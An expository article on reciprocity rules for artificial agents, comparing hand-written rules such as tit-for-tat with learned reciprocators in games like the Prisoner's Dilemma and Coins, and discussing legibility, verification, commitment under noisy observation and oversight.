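# Hand-written and learned reciprocity rules: which can be read, verified and trusted

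## Reciprocity rules, and what it takes to read, predict or verify one

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation, and defection with some kind of penalty. In game theory and in the design of artificial agents, a reciprocity rule is a policy that makes an agent's cooperation depend on how its partner has behaved. In a hand-written (or engineered) rule, a designer specifies which behaviour counts as a breach and what response follows. Learned reciprocity is behaviour that training produces without anyone spelling it out. It is stored in the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

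The dispute is over whether designers should prefer hand-written reciprocity rules because other parties can inspect them, predict what they will do and rely on them as commitments. Ten lines of code are easier to read than ten million weights, which favors the hand-written kind. The choice is less clear in games richer than the one that made short rules well known, and also because being able to inspect a rule is different from being able to predict what it will do or rely on it.

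### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

Most of this work starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs most authors use, the outcomes are these (own payoff first, partner's second):

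| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are called the temptation (T = 5), the reward (R = 3), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, substantially revised 2025) explains. Authors often also require R to be at least the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

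When the game is repeated, a player who defects can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. But if both know exactly how many rounds there will be, the argument for defection returns. The last round is a one-off game, so both defect in it. Play in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the last, so both defect there too, and so on back to the first round. For this reason, theorists usually leave the end open and use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. It can stand for the probability that another round follows or for the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff, and the mathematics is nearly the same either way. With δ = 0.9 as a probability, a game lasts ten rounds on average.

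Tit-for-tat (TFT) is the best-known reciprocity rule for this repeated game. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport's program of that name won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The whole rule fits in a machine with two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, so it needs only one bit of memory. The machine starts in the cooperating state. After each round, it goes to the cooperating state if the partner cooperated and to the defecting state if the partner defected, regardless of its current state.

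A partner who knows the rule can work out the best reply by hand. Steady cooperation against TFT scores 3 every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ). Constant defection scores 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which is higher only if δ is below 1/2. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is tempting over a wider range of δ. It scores 5 and then 0 where cooperation would have scored 3 and 3, so it does better when 5 exceeds 3 + 3δ, or when δ is below 2/3. Above 2/3, no pattern of defection beats steady cooperation. Axelrod counted this clarity among the reasons for TFT's success, and the case for hand-written rules grew out of that claim.

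### Coins, where no move is marked "defect"

Few interactions outside the laboratory offer an explicit choice between cooperating and defecting. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced a small grid game called Coins to study cooperation without that explicit choice. Two players, red and blue, move around a 5 by 5 board on which red and blue coins keep appearing. A player gets 1 point for stepping onto any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair does best when each player collects only its own colour, but each is tempted to take every coin. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test suite for models that handle images as well as text, includes a version of the game.

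If both players ignore colour, each can expect to score zero, according to *JaxMARL* (2023), which describes a software library of such games. This is because every coin gives its taker 1 point, and half the coins also take 2 points from the other player.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some networks to maximise their own score and others to maximise the joint score, then matched them against each other. Two cooperative networks scored about 68 each, and two selfish ones about 2 each. The differences in their results imply that when a selfish network met a cooperative one, the selfish network scored about 109 and its partner about −56. These scores follow the Prisoner's Dilemma order, T > R > P > S, but they measure whole policies over a whole game, while a player partway through a game sees only individual steps.

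Suppose blue steps left. If the nearest coin on that side is blue, the step does red no harm. If it is red, blue may be going to take it, but red loses nothing until blue reaches the coin, perhaps three moves later, and blue may only be passing. Copying the partner's last move, the core of TFT, would make red step left too, which would not repay blue for anything.

The usual framework for such situations is the Markov game. It has a set of states (in Coins, the positions of the players and coins), a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions, and a reward for each player. A policy is a map from states to probabilities over actions. TFT is a policy for a game whose state includes the partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent which sees only the current Coins board cannot reciprocate,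 because the board does not show who took which coins. The agent needs a memory, either one learned in training or a tally that a designer specifies.

A reciprocity rule also needs a way to decide what to enter in its tally. A designer can sometimes label actions by hand, as Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) did for one of their agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Picking up a coin that penalises the other player counted as −1, everything else counted as 0, and offences counted for less as they got older. This works in the game Coins because the designer knows which colour of coin penalises the other player, and the harm is immediate. In another of their games, a river slowly fills with waste unless somebody leaves the apple field to clean it. Deciding what counts as a defection there, and when it happened, takes much more judgement.

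A value estimate is the more general tool. It is a prediction, usually made by a trained network or by simulation, of the future reward that follows an action. In reinforcement learning, it is written as Q(s, a), the discounted reward a player can expect after taking action a in state s if both players then follow stated policies. Suppose a red coin is three steps to blue's left and the discount is 0.9 per step. If blue goes on to take the coin on its third move, red loses 2 points two steps after the first move, so that first move lowers red's expected reward by 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. If blue turns aside, red loses nothing, so the estimate depends on what blue is assumed to do next.

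To judge a partner's move, an agent compares two such estimates, one for the actual move and one for the move a cooperative partner would have made. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent does this by simulating many copies of the game from the actual move and equally many from the cooperative one, with both players following cooperative policies from then on. It then takes the difference in the partner's average reward. A positive difference means that the partner gained by deviating. Eccles and colleagues' second agent instead uses a network to estimate how the partner's action affects the agent's own future reward.

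Some evidence suggests that judging moves by their value matters. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strategy named Grim, which treats any departure from its own version of cooperative play as defection and then defects permanently. Against a copy of itself, Grim scored 2, no better than two selfish networks, while their own design, which judges by value and punishes for a limited time, scored 63. Two cooperative players can easily take different routes to the same coins, and a rule that checks for exact moves will count that as defection. Part of the gap may also come from Grim's permanent punishment.

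Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can observe the condition "my partner defected", but in Coins it has to be calculated. A designer may still write the rule in plain words, such as "punish if the partner has gained too much by deviating", but a reader can't tell from those words which moves will trigger the punishment.

### Legible, predictable, verifiable, committed

People who call a reciprocity rule "transparent" may mean any of four things. A rule is legible if a reader can tell from it what the agent will do. An agent is predictable if an observer can forecast its behaviour, with or without reading the rule. An agent is verifiable if someone who does not trust its owner can check that it has a stated property, such as never defecting first. Its commitments are credible if others have good reason to expect it to keep its promises about future behaviour.

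Roboticists use "legible" and "predictable" differently. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the terms, calls behaviour legible when it narrows down which goal a robot is pursuing, and predictable when it narrows down which plan the robot will follow towards a goal the observer already knows. A robot whose first step rules out all but one of three destinations is legible in this sense. Here, "legible" describes the text of a rule rather than a movement.

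A reciprocity rule can be easy to read but hard to predict, or the reverse. Generous tit-for-tat is a variant of TFT that forgives a defection with some fixed probability, say one in three. A reader can learn the whole rule, including the exact odds, but nobody, not even its owner, can predict whether it will forgive the next defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes strategies that learning algorithms have tuned against a large library of older ones, and calls them "rather opaque" because it is difficult to work out what one of them would do at a given point. An observer can still record how often such a strategy returns cooperation or retaliates, and make forecasts from the record.

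A good record does not make an agent verifiable. If a network running on its owner's server has copied its partner's last move in a thousand observed rounds, the best prediction is that it will do so again in round 1,001. But an outsider cannot verify from this record that the network never defects first, because that claim covers every possible history, including those nobody has seen. A network with an exception built in for round 1,001 would have left the same record. The outsider also cannot inspect the network or tell whether it is the same one that answered yesterday.

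Suppose the owner publishes the source code of plain TFT, and the partner, using any test it likes, correctly confirms that the program now running never defects first. That evening the owner replaces the program. Readable code can be verified, but it is not a commitment if its owner can replace it at any time. The philosophical literature on "transparent" players raised the same problem long before anyone applied it to software. If everyone can see a player's intention, the Encyclopedia asks, why should anyone expect the player to carry it out when ignoring it gives a higher payoff? One answer in that literature is to have the player choose an irrevocable procedure instead of an intention at the moment of action, but with software, somebody has to make the procedure irrevocable.

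Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call anything that makes a promise binding a "commitment device". Some devices penalise breaking the promise and others make breaking it impossible. Their examples include a reputation worth protecting, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts, and tamper-proof hardware. A commitment device can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if its partner cooperates, the partner gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If the player instead bound itself to cooperate unconditionally, the partner could get 5 by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues think conditional promises are harder to make binding, probably because they tie the agent to more complicated behaviour.

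A commitment need not be legible, either. An owner could deposit a sum with a third party, to be forfeit if its agent defects first, and let a completely opaque network do the playing. With a large enough deposit, and a third party able to recognise a defection, a partner could rely on that arrangement without understanding the network at all. (In Coins the second condition is the awkward one.)

### Partners and overseers

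How much each property matters depends on who is assessing the agent. A partner deciding whether to cooperate with the agent needs to know only how it will respond to that partner's moves over their remaining rounds. A long record of the agent's behavior may be enough, or a deposit that covers the partner's possible loss.

An overseer, such as a developer's safety team, a marketplace operator or a regulator, has to decide whether to let the agent operate at all. That means considering how the agent will treat partners it has not yet met and how it will affect people outside the game. Two pricing agents that reciprocate perfectly may serve each other well, for example, but a competition authority may regard them as a cartel. Overseers can also often demand things that a rival's agent will never get, such as the weights, the training records or a ban on changing the program without notice.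 Showing that a hand-written rule reassures partners therefore does not show that it helps overseers, or vice versa.

The question is whether partners and overseers can read, predict or verify a hand-written reciprocity rule, or rely on an agent's commitment to it, well enough to justify choosing it over a learned rule. There are four competing positions. Defenders of hand-written rules hold that partners cooperate with a short, explicit rule because they can see what it rewards and punishes. Advocates of learned reciprocity reply that moves in realistic settings aren't labelled as cooperation or defection, so an agent has to learn what counts as cooperation as well as when to return it. Researchers on program equilibrium would let agents read one another's source code before acting, and look for sets of programs in which no owner would gain by replacing their own. Others would use an automated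 search to find the rule, but only among programs that a person can read.

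## The case for rules written by hand

The first argument for writing a reciprocity rule by hand is that an agent can gain when its partner understands the rule. A partner who recognises TFT soon finds that the best response is to cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) attributed TFT's success partly to this clarity. For clarity to help, he thought, other players must expect that they might meet TFT, recognise it easily, and see without much trouble that exploiting it doesn't pay. TFT never defects more often than its partner has, so it can't outscore anyone in a single game and does well only by getting partners to cooperate.

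A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants its partner to cooperate, and the partner has no reason to do so unless its own moves affect what it gets back. Hiding a plan can therefore hurt the player, whereas in chess it helps because an opponent's loss is the player's gain. Some programs in Axelrod's tournaments followed rules that were so complicated and relied so much on chance that other programs couldn't tell them from random play. Random play doesn't reward cooperation, so the sensible reply is to defect. Axelrod doubted that explaining a complicated rule in words would help much, because a partner may suspect that the rule's owner made up the explanation.

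Axelrod has less evidence for clarity than for some other traits, such as never defecting first. In his first tournament, all of the top eight entries had that trait and none of the bottom seven did. He has no such count for clarity, which he offers as one way to explain TFT's results. His programs also couldn't read one another's rules. They could respond only to the moves so far, and he deliberately left enforceable promises out of the game. Clarity could therefore affect them only as predictability, and a neural network that reliably copied its partner's last move would have been just as predictable as TFT. Defenders of hand-written rules need a further reason, and the best one is that a partner often has to decide before it has seen many moves.

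### What an agent has to make visible

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling worked on the related problem of why a bargainer might want fewer options. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. In one of his examples, which the book chapter *Commitment Tactics* quotes, union negotiators will look incompetent to their members if they settle for much less than $2. The negotiators can't accept less without losing their positions or their hold over the members. Management knows this and has to choose between paying and facing a strike.

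*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) takes two conditions from Schelling's work: a commitment must be irreversible, and the other side must reliably learn of it. Neither condition requires a full account of how the bargainer behaves. In Schelling's example, management has to see that the negotiators cannot move from $2, but it doesn't need to know what they would do about holidays or pensions.

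Dafoe and colleagues are more interested in conditional promises. When an agent promises to cooperate if and only if its partner does, the partner has to know the condition and believe that something enforces it. One of their examples is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same promise. The condition is in writing, so each state can tell when its own promise takes effect. Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to develop formal languages for such commitments, and note that automated contracts can already make some of them binding without a central authority.

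Hand-written code can include a condition like that, and a partner who reads the code before the first move can see the pattern Axelrod cared about. But reading the code doesn't prove that its owner can't change it, and Schelling would insist on that proof. This limit matters less in a long game, because an owner whose partner also plays tit for tat gains nothing by changing the code.

### Why cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat

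No strategy does better against a known TFT player than always cooperating once the discount factor δ reaches 2/3. Axelrod's proof takes about a page because TFT's choice depends only on the other player's last move. A player who has just defected against TFT is in the same position as after any earlier defection, so if a next move is best once, it is best every time. The same holds after cooperation. That leaves four plans to compare: always cooperate, always defect, alternate starting with a defection, and alternate starting with cooperation. The fourth is the third with one round of cooperation in front, so it can't beat both the first and the third.

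Alternating from a defection earns T, then S, then T again, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation, at R/(1 − δ), does at least as well when R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

The threshold for constant defection is only 1/2, so neither constant defection nor alternating beats cooperating when δ is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, cooperating scores 30 points, alternating scores 26.3 and constant defection scores 14.

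Axelrod calls a rule "collectively stable" if nobody can do better with a different rule when everyone else is using that one. TFT is collectively stable under the same condition. In an endnote he adds that when one player has committed to a rule, copying it is a best reply for the other player if and only if the rule is collectively stable. A designer who publishes TFT for a long game can therefore give the partner's designer a short proof that copying it is a best reply. A published network has no such proof unless somebody first shows that it behaves like TFT.

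### How much trust a partner needs

A partner may not be sure which program it faces. Suppose it believes with probability p that the other agent plays TFT, and with probability 1 − p that the other agent always defects. At δ = 0.9, its expected totals are these:

| Partner's reply | Against TFT | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Play TFT** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

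A partner that trusts a constant defector loses 1 point, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and defects after that. If it refuses to trust a real TFT player, it loses 16. Playing TFT is therefore the better reply when 16p ≥ 1 − p, where p is the probability that the other player uses TFT, or when p is at least 1/17. Axelrod found the same fraction for a population that mixes at random, where TFT players outscore constant defectors once they make up more than 1 in 17.

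For other values of δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). A mistake loses 1 point however long the game is likely to last, but cooperation gains less in a shorter game. At δ = 2/3 the gain is only 2 points, so the partner needs p to be at least 1/3.

These thresholds understate the confidence needed to trust the other agent, because they compare only two replies. A cautious partner can defect in the first round, see whether the other agent cooperated, and cooperate from then on if it did. TESTER, an entry in Axelrod's second tournament, opened in much this way. At δ = 0.9 this earns 29.3 against TFT and 10 against a constant defector. Cooperating from the start does at least as well only if 0.7p ≥ 1 − p, so p must be at least 10/17. The general threshold is 1/(3δ − 1).

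| δ | Average rounds | Trust needed for TFT to beat constant defection | Trust needed for TFT to beat testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 51% |

Verifying a program in advance is most useful in short games, because a partner needs more trust to cooperate in them. In a three-round game, a partner cooperates at once only if it is certain that it is facing a TFT player. If it tests a real TFT player instead, the test and the retaliation that follows reduce the pair's joint score by about 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent in a ten-round game. In a hundred-round game the loss is negligible, so the partner can find out what it is facing by playing.

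A constant defector is easy to catch because it defects in the first round. An agent that copies its partner faithfully until an unusually valuable round, then defects, is harder to catch. When the stakes vary, reading the code can therefore be quite useful even in a long relationship.

### What an overseer gets from a short rule

A partner's willingness to cooperate with a rule doesn't show that the rule is fair. Suppose a published rule cooperates for three rounds, defects in the fourth, and repeats this cycle, but defects forever if the partner ever defects. A patient partner averages 2.25 points a round by always cooperating and little more than 1 by refusing, so it cooperates, and the rule's owner averages 3.5. A more convincing commitment from the owner leaves the partner less able to hold out for better terms. An overseer reading the program would find the fourth-round clause in a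 minute and could refuse to approve it.

A short rule can also be tested exhaustively. TFT has two states, and the partner has two possible moves in each, so an auditor who can set the state needs only four tests to cover everything the rule can do. From those results, the auditor can prove that TFT never defects first. The auditor can also prove that TFT never ends a game more than 5 points behind its partner, because after exploiting TFT, the partner must let it score 5 points before exploiting it again. An auditor who can only watch a program from outside has no such list of cases. If the program might respond to the whole history of play, the partner's moves in the first 20 rounds can form more than a million different sequences.

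An auditor can use the same method to find faults. Two copies of TFT have four joint states. If both are cooperating, they go on cooperating. But if one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first returns to cooperation, and they then take turns defecting until another accident occurs. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The auditor can discover this on paper before anyone deploys the agents, and the designer can add some forgiveness and have the auditor check the new version. Dafoe and colleagues point to an automated form of this work called "model checking", in which software checks whether a system meets a formally stated objective.

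The overseer's last reason for preferring a hand-written rule is responsibility. Suppose an agent punishes a partner that did nothing wrong. With a hand-written rule, an investigator can ask whether the program departed from its specification or the specification itself was at fault. In the second case, somebody chose the line that caused the punishment. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tamper-proof recordings from the sensors of self-driving cars could provide evidence after an accident, and an investigator could run a similar record of play through the rule. A stored copy of a neural network would allow this too, and a company that deploys a network is still answerable for the network's actions. With a written rule, the company can also identify the decision behind the punishment and defend or correct it.

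All of this is easiest when the rule's inputs are as simple as "the partner defected". Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent for games like Coins, has a short written rule, but that rule relies on trained networks, so four tests would cover very little of the agent's behavior.

### When the partner's information is slightly wrong

So far the partner has either known the rule or had a fixed degree of trust in it. An inspection report can also be mistaken, and Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a very small chance of error can remove the whole advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example (leader's first, follower's second):

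| | Follower picks A | Follower picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader picks A** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader picks B** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns more from B whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they choose at the same time, both pick B and the leader gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice before choosing, the leader picks A, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

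Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's choice one time in a hundred. If the follower is sure that the leader will pick A, it must treat any report of B as a mistake and pick A regardless. The leader can then switch to B and get 6. Certain commitment to A is therefore no longer an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to pick B, just as if they had chosen at the same time.

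Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out strategies that randomise. With 1 percent noise, there is another equilibrium in which the leader picks A 99 percent of the time. The follower always picks A after a report of A, and does so about 49 percent of the time after a report of B. The leader averages 4.99, about a hundredth of a point less than without noise. Turocy finds an equilibrium of this kind whenever the report is right at least three times in four. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the reply to games with more players. Apart from exceptional cases, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when the noise is small.

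By the same reasoning, inspecting programs still works when the inspection is imperfect, provided the partner is ready to act on bad reports. Suppose an owner enters a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and submits either a program that cooperates if and only if the partner does, or one that always defects. The partner receives an inspection report that is right 99 percent of the time. If the partner trusts the owner so much that it ignores bad reports, the owner can submit the defector and collect 5. In the equilibrium that corresponds to van Damme and Hurkens's, the owner submits the conditional program 98 percent of the time, and the partner cooperates after about half of the bad reports. The owner averages 2.99 and the partner 2.94, compared with 3 each under perfect inspection.

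Players still have to reach the good equilibrium rather than the bad one. Van Damme and Hurkens gave theoretical grounds for expecting the good one. Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students, split between no noise, 1 percent noise and 10 percent noise, in a game much like Bagwell's. Each group had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against changing opponents. With 1 percent noise, the number of leaders choosing the commitment action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10 percent noise, it rose from 7 to 14. This is the opposite of what Bagwell's argument implies, although five rounds of one game is a small test. Without noise, only 14 leaders chose that action in the last round, which Huck and Müller attributed mostly to boredom.

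Software that learns by trial and error may behave differently from students. In *Loss of Commitment?*, Schlag and Oechsler compared several models of learning and evolution in Bagwell's example. Only one model always led to the commitment outcome. In typical cases, the players reached the outcome they would have reached without commitment, even when the noise was vanishingly small. A designer who relies on inspection therefore has some reason to write the partner's response to a bad report by hand as well.

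A related problem arises when reading the rule takes effort. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader's move takes even a little effort, this can destroy the value of commitment, just as noise can. A follower who is sure what it will find won't make the effort to look, so the leader can cheat. Short code takes less effort to read than a large network, but on this argument any effort at all is enough to cause the problem. However, the same paper finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how much effort to put into getting a more accurate signal.

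Noise and reading costs don't threaten cooperation between two tit-for-tat players in a long game. When δ is above 2/3, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so an owner would gain nothing by secretly switching programs, even if nobody inspected the new one. Noise and reading costs are a problem only in short games, where inspection was supposed to help most and where a hand-written rule needs partners who keep checking it.

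## The case for learned reciprocity

Advocates of learned reciprocity point to games where a designer can't easily say in advance what counts as a defection. Cooperation also comes in degrees, so the sensible reply to a slightly selfish partner may be to become slightly less generous. With more than two players, punishment can also harm bystanders. If an agent stops cleaning a river because one neighbour is idle, everyone who depends on the river suffers. Advocates therefore argue that an agent should learn from experience how players' actions affect one another and how to respond. In their view, nobody needs to read the resulting network, because partners can judge it by its conduct, as people judge one another.

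### Matching a partner's niceness

In 2019, Eccles and colleagues made an early direct comparison between hand-coded and learned ways of judging a partner. They trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" were ordinary selfish learners. "Imitators" received the game's own reward plus an extra reward for treating the innovator as well, or as badly, as it treated them. The extra reward depended on each agent's "niceness" N, a running score of how its recent actions affected the other player:

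extra reward = −(N of imitator − N of innovator)²

This is highest, at zero, when the two scores match. Each action's weight in the score shrinks by 5 percent per step.

The hand-coded niceness score for Coins counts −1 for every coin that penalises the other player. If the innovator has just taken one of the imitator's coins and took another ten steps ago, its niceness is −(1 + 0.95¹⁰), or about −1.6. An imitator that has taken none of the innovator's coins scores 0, so its penalty is 1.6² = 2.56 before scaling. If it takes one coin in return, the penalty drops to 0.36. Once the innovator sticks to its own colour, both scores drift back to zero and more retaliation would add to the penalty. Training therefore pushes the imitator towards something like tit-for-tat without a hand-written rule for when to retaliate.

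The hand-coded version needs a new score for every game. In Cleanup, the game with the polluted river, Eccles and colleagues counted each piece of waste an agent removed. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the players have stripped bare never recovers. The researchers saw no clear measure of good behaviour there, so they scored each apple eaten by the number of other apples close to it, up to three.

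In the learned version, a "niceness network" replaces the score. It estimates the imitator's future reward twice, first from the innovator's current situation alone (V) and then from that situation and the innovator's action (Q). The niceness of the action is Q − V. In Coins, the network gave an average of −0.35 to actions that took the wrong coin and almost exactly zero to all other actions. In one episode shown in the paper, it also gave lower values to steps towards the imitator's coin.

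Both versions did better than selfish agents in Coins. In the other two games, Cleanup and Harvest, groups of one innovator and four imitators also did better than selfish groups. The learned network came close to the hand-coded score in Cleanup, but in Harvest the hand-coded score gave better results after less training. The innovators' good behaviour depended on the imitators. When copies of a trained innovator kept learning in Cleanup without imitators, they soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell.

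Eccles and colleagues admitted that neither version matched the near-perfect cooperation of Lerer and Peysakhovich's earlier agent in Coins. They gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They explained the gap with Axelrod's point about clarity. The earlier agent switches between full cooperation and full defection, which gives a selfish learner a clearer signal than a gradual change does. Graded responses, supposedly an advantage of learning, were a disadvantage here.

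The 2019 results therefore favour hand-written rules wherever the designer knows what to count. Eccles and colleagues based their case for learned reciprocity on games where the designer doesn't know this, or where nobody can simulate the game accurately enough to judge a move. Cleanup also has no single cooperative policy to compare a partner with, because some players must clean while others eat. But the network Eccles and colleagues used is trained on the innovator's play and then used to judge the imitator's, so both players need the same actions, observations and payoffs, which rules out pairs such as a buyer and a seller.

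### Learned reciprocators since 2019

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) replaced matching with a running balance. It rises when a partner's action increases the agent's expected reward and falls when the agent returns the favour. The agent earns extra reward for helping while the balance is positive and for harming while it is negative. Two of these agents quickly learned to collect coins of their own colour in the game Coins, and one of them could teach a selfish learner to do the same.

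In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, their agent cycled. It taught a selfish learner to cooperate, began to exploit it, and then returned to cooperation after the learner started defecting. Zhou and colleagues traced this to the way the account measures a favour against what the partner usually does. Once the partner always cooperates, its cooperation is no better than usual and earns no credit. The niceness network has the same weakness, because Q − V also compares an action with the innovator's current habits. A partner that took the agent's coins whenever it could would eventually score about zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared each move with a fixed cooperative policy, so persistent bad behaviour still counted as bad. An owner could stop the cycling by freezing the network after training, but a partner would want to know at which point in the cycle it was frozen.

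Eccles and colleagues suggested combining a learned judgement of what to reciprocate with an all-or-nothing response. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built an agent much like this. It sees only its own reward, and estimates its partner's as if it were in the partner's position. Its cooperative policy maximises its own expected reward plus a weighted share of that estimate, while its defecting policy subtracts the estimate instead. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a tally of how far the partner's actions fall short of what its own cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

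Morri and colleagues tested the switch in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the temptation payoff was 4 rather than 5. The cooperative policy alone averaged 0.7 points a round against a selfish learner, which averaged 3.7. With the switch, the pair together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, while two selfish learners together earned 2. The switch helped less in a small version of Cleanup, where the joint reward was 16 with it, 18 with the cooperative policy alone and 14 for two selfish learners, and the margins of error over five runs overlapped. They also used only two players, which makes it obvious whom to punish. They set the threshold and the length of the punishment themselves and leave learning them to future work, so a new method in this line still relies on a hand-written response seven years after Eccles and colleagues.

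Learning also doesn't produce reciprocity automatically. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models with standard reinforcement learning in three two-player games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the moves. The models started with cooperative tendencies and ended up greedy in all three. A different method, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to the training signal that strengthens actions that help the partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and weakens them if it has done worse. Models trained this way cooperated with each other and punished greedy players, and a frozen copy held up against a selfish learner that was training to beat it. The method needs both players' rewards, but only during training.

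The choice of training partners also matters. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports cooperation in a small version of Cleanup among agents that trained with a mixture of simple learners and agents like themselves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) also trained networks with a mixture of partners, in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple partners with random fixed strategies. Networks that had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they faced learned to cooperate, but networks that were told at the start ended up defecting against each other.

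That result is only weak evidence against openness. The networks received the exact strategy of each simple partner, but for another learner they received only a flag identifying it as a learner, which didn't indicate whether it would reciprocate. Weis and colleagues think that having to adapt to an unknown partner makes each network open to pressure from the other, and that this mutual pressure leads to cooperation. If so, the flag removed the need to adapt. It doesn't follow that a network would defect after reading a rule that rewards cooperation.

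For groups, the most developed learned approach uses reputation. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* by Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), players meet in pairs, one decides how much to give, and the other then publishes a rating of the giver between 0 and 1. An agent's action can therefore affect its own income only through several other players' opinions. The learning agent builds models of the other players from public observations and calculates how a change in its behaviour would eventually affect its own income. It reached 99 percent of the reward that full cooperation would bring, while standard learning methods settled on treating everyone alike. But the learner joined a fixed population that followed norms theorists had written down years earlier. The paper shows that an agent can learn to fit into a society with written rules, but it does not show that learned agents can sustain a society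 by themselves.

### An agent for games that nobody has listed

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* that short rules such as tit-for-tat need replacing whenever the game changes slightly. The best rule depends on how often players make mistakes, how many actions they have, and whether they move together or in turn. In the paper's simulations of the ordinary simultaneous game, the most successful short rule was win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round. When players took turns, the best was Forgiver, which retaliates once after being exploited and then cooperates again. Neither rule can be applied to a game with unlabelled actions and payoffs that change every round.

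Their alternative, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has no list of moves. It values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff, multiplied by its belief that the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator:

U = own payoff + Σ (other's payoff × belief that the other is the same type)

The Bayesian Reciprocator updates its beliefs about other players' types by Bayes' rule after every action it sees. Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He gives if he thinks the chance that she is the same type is above 1/3. He starts with that chance at 50 percent, and puts 25 percent each on her being selfish or altruistic. If Alice moves first and gives nothing, his belief that she is the same type falls below 5 percent, assuming that players slip up 2.5 percent of the time. Bob then refuses to give, as TFT would, but he would still consider giving if the gift were worth 50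 times its cost. If Alice instead gives nothing after Bob has refused her, his belief that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator rises to about 66 percent, because her refusal looks like fair retaliation and nearly rules out that she is an altruist.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator on randomly generated games in which no two decisions were the same. In evolutionary simulations, where successful types spread, it became the most common type when pairs played together for at least three rounds. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the short cooperative rules broke down when players made mistakes more than 10 percent of the time, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many mistakes. It was more sensitive to misperception than to these mistakes. When players met only once and relied on reputation, selfish players took over once observers misread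 about 7.5 percent of actions.

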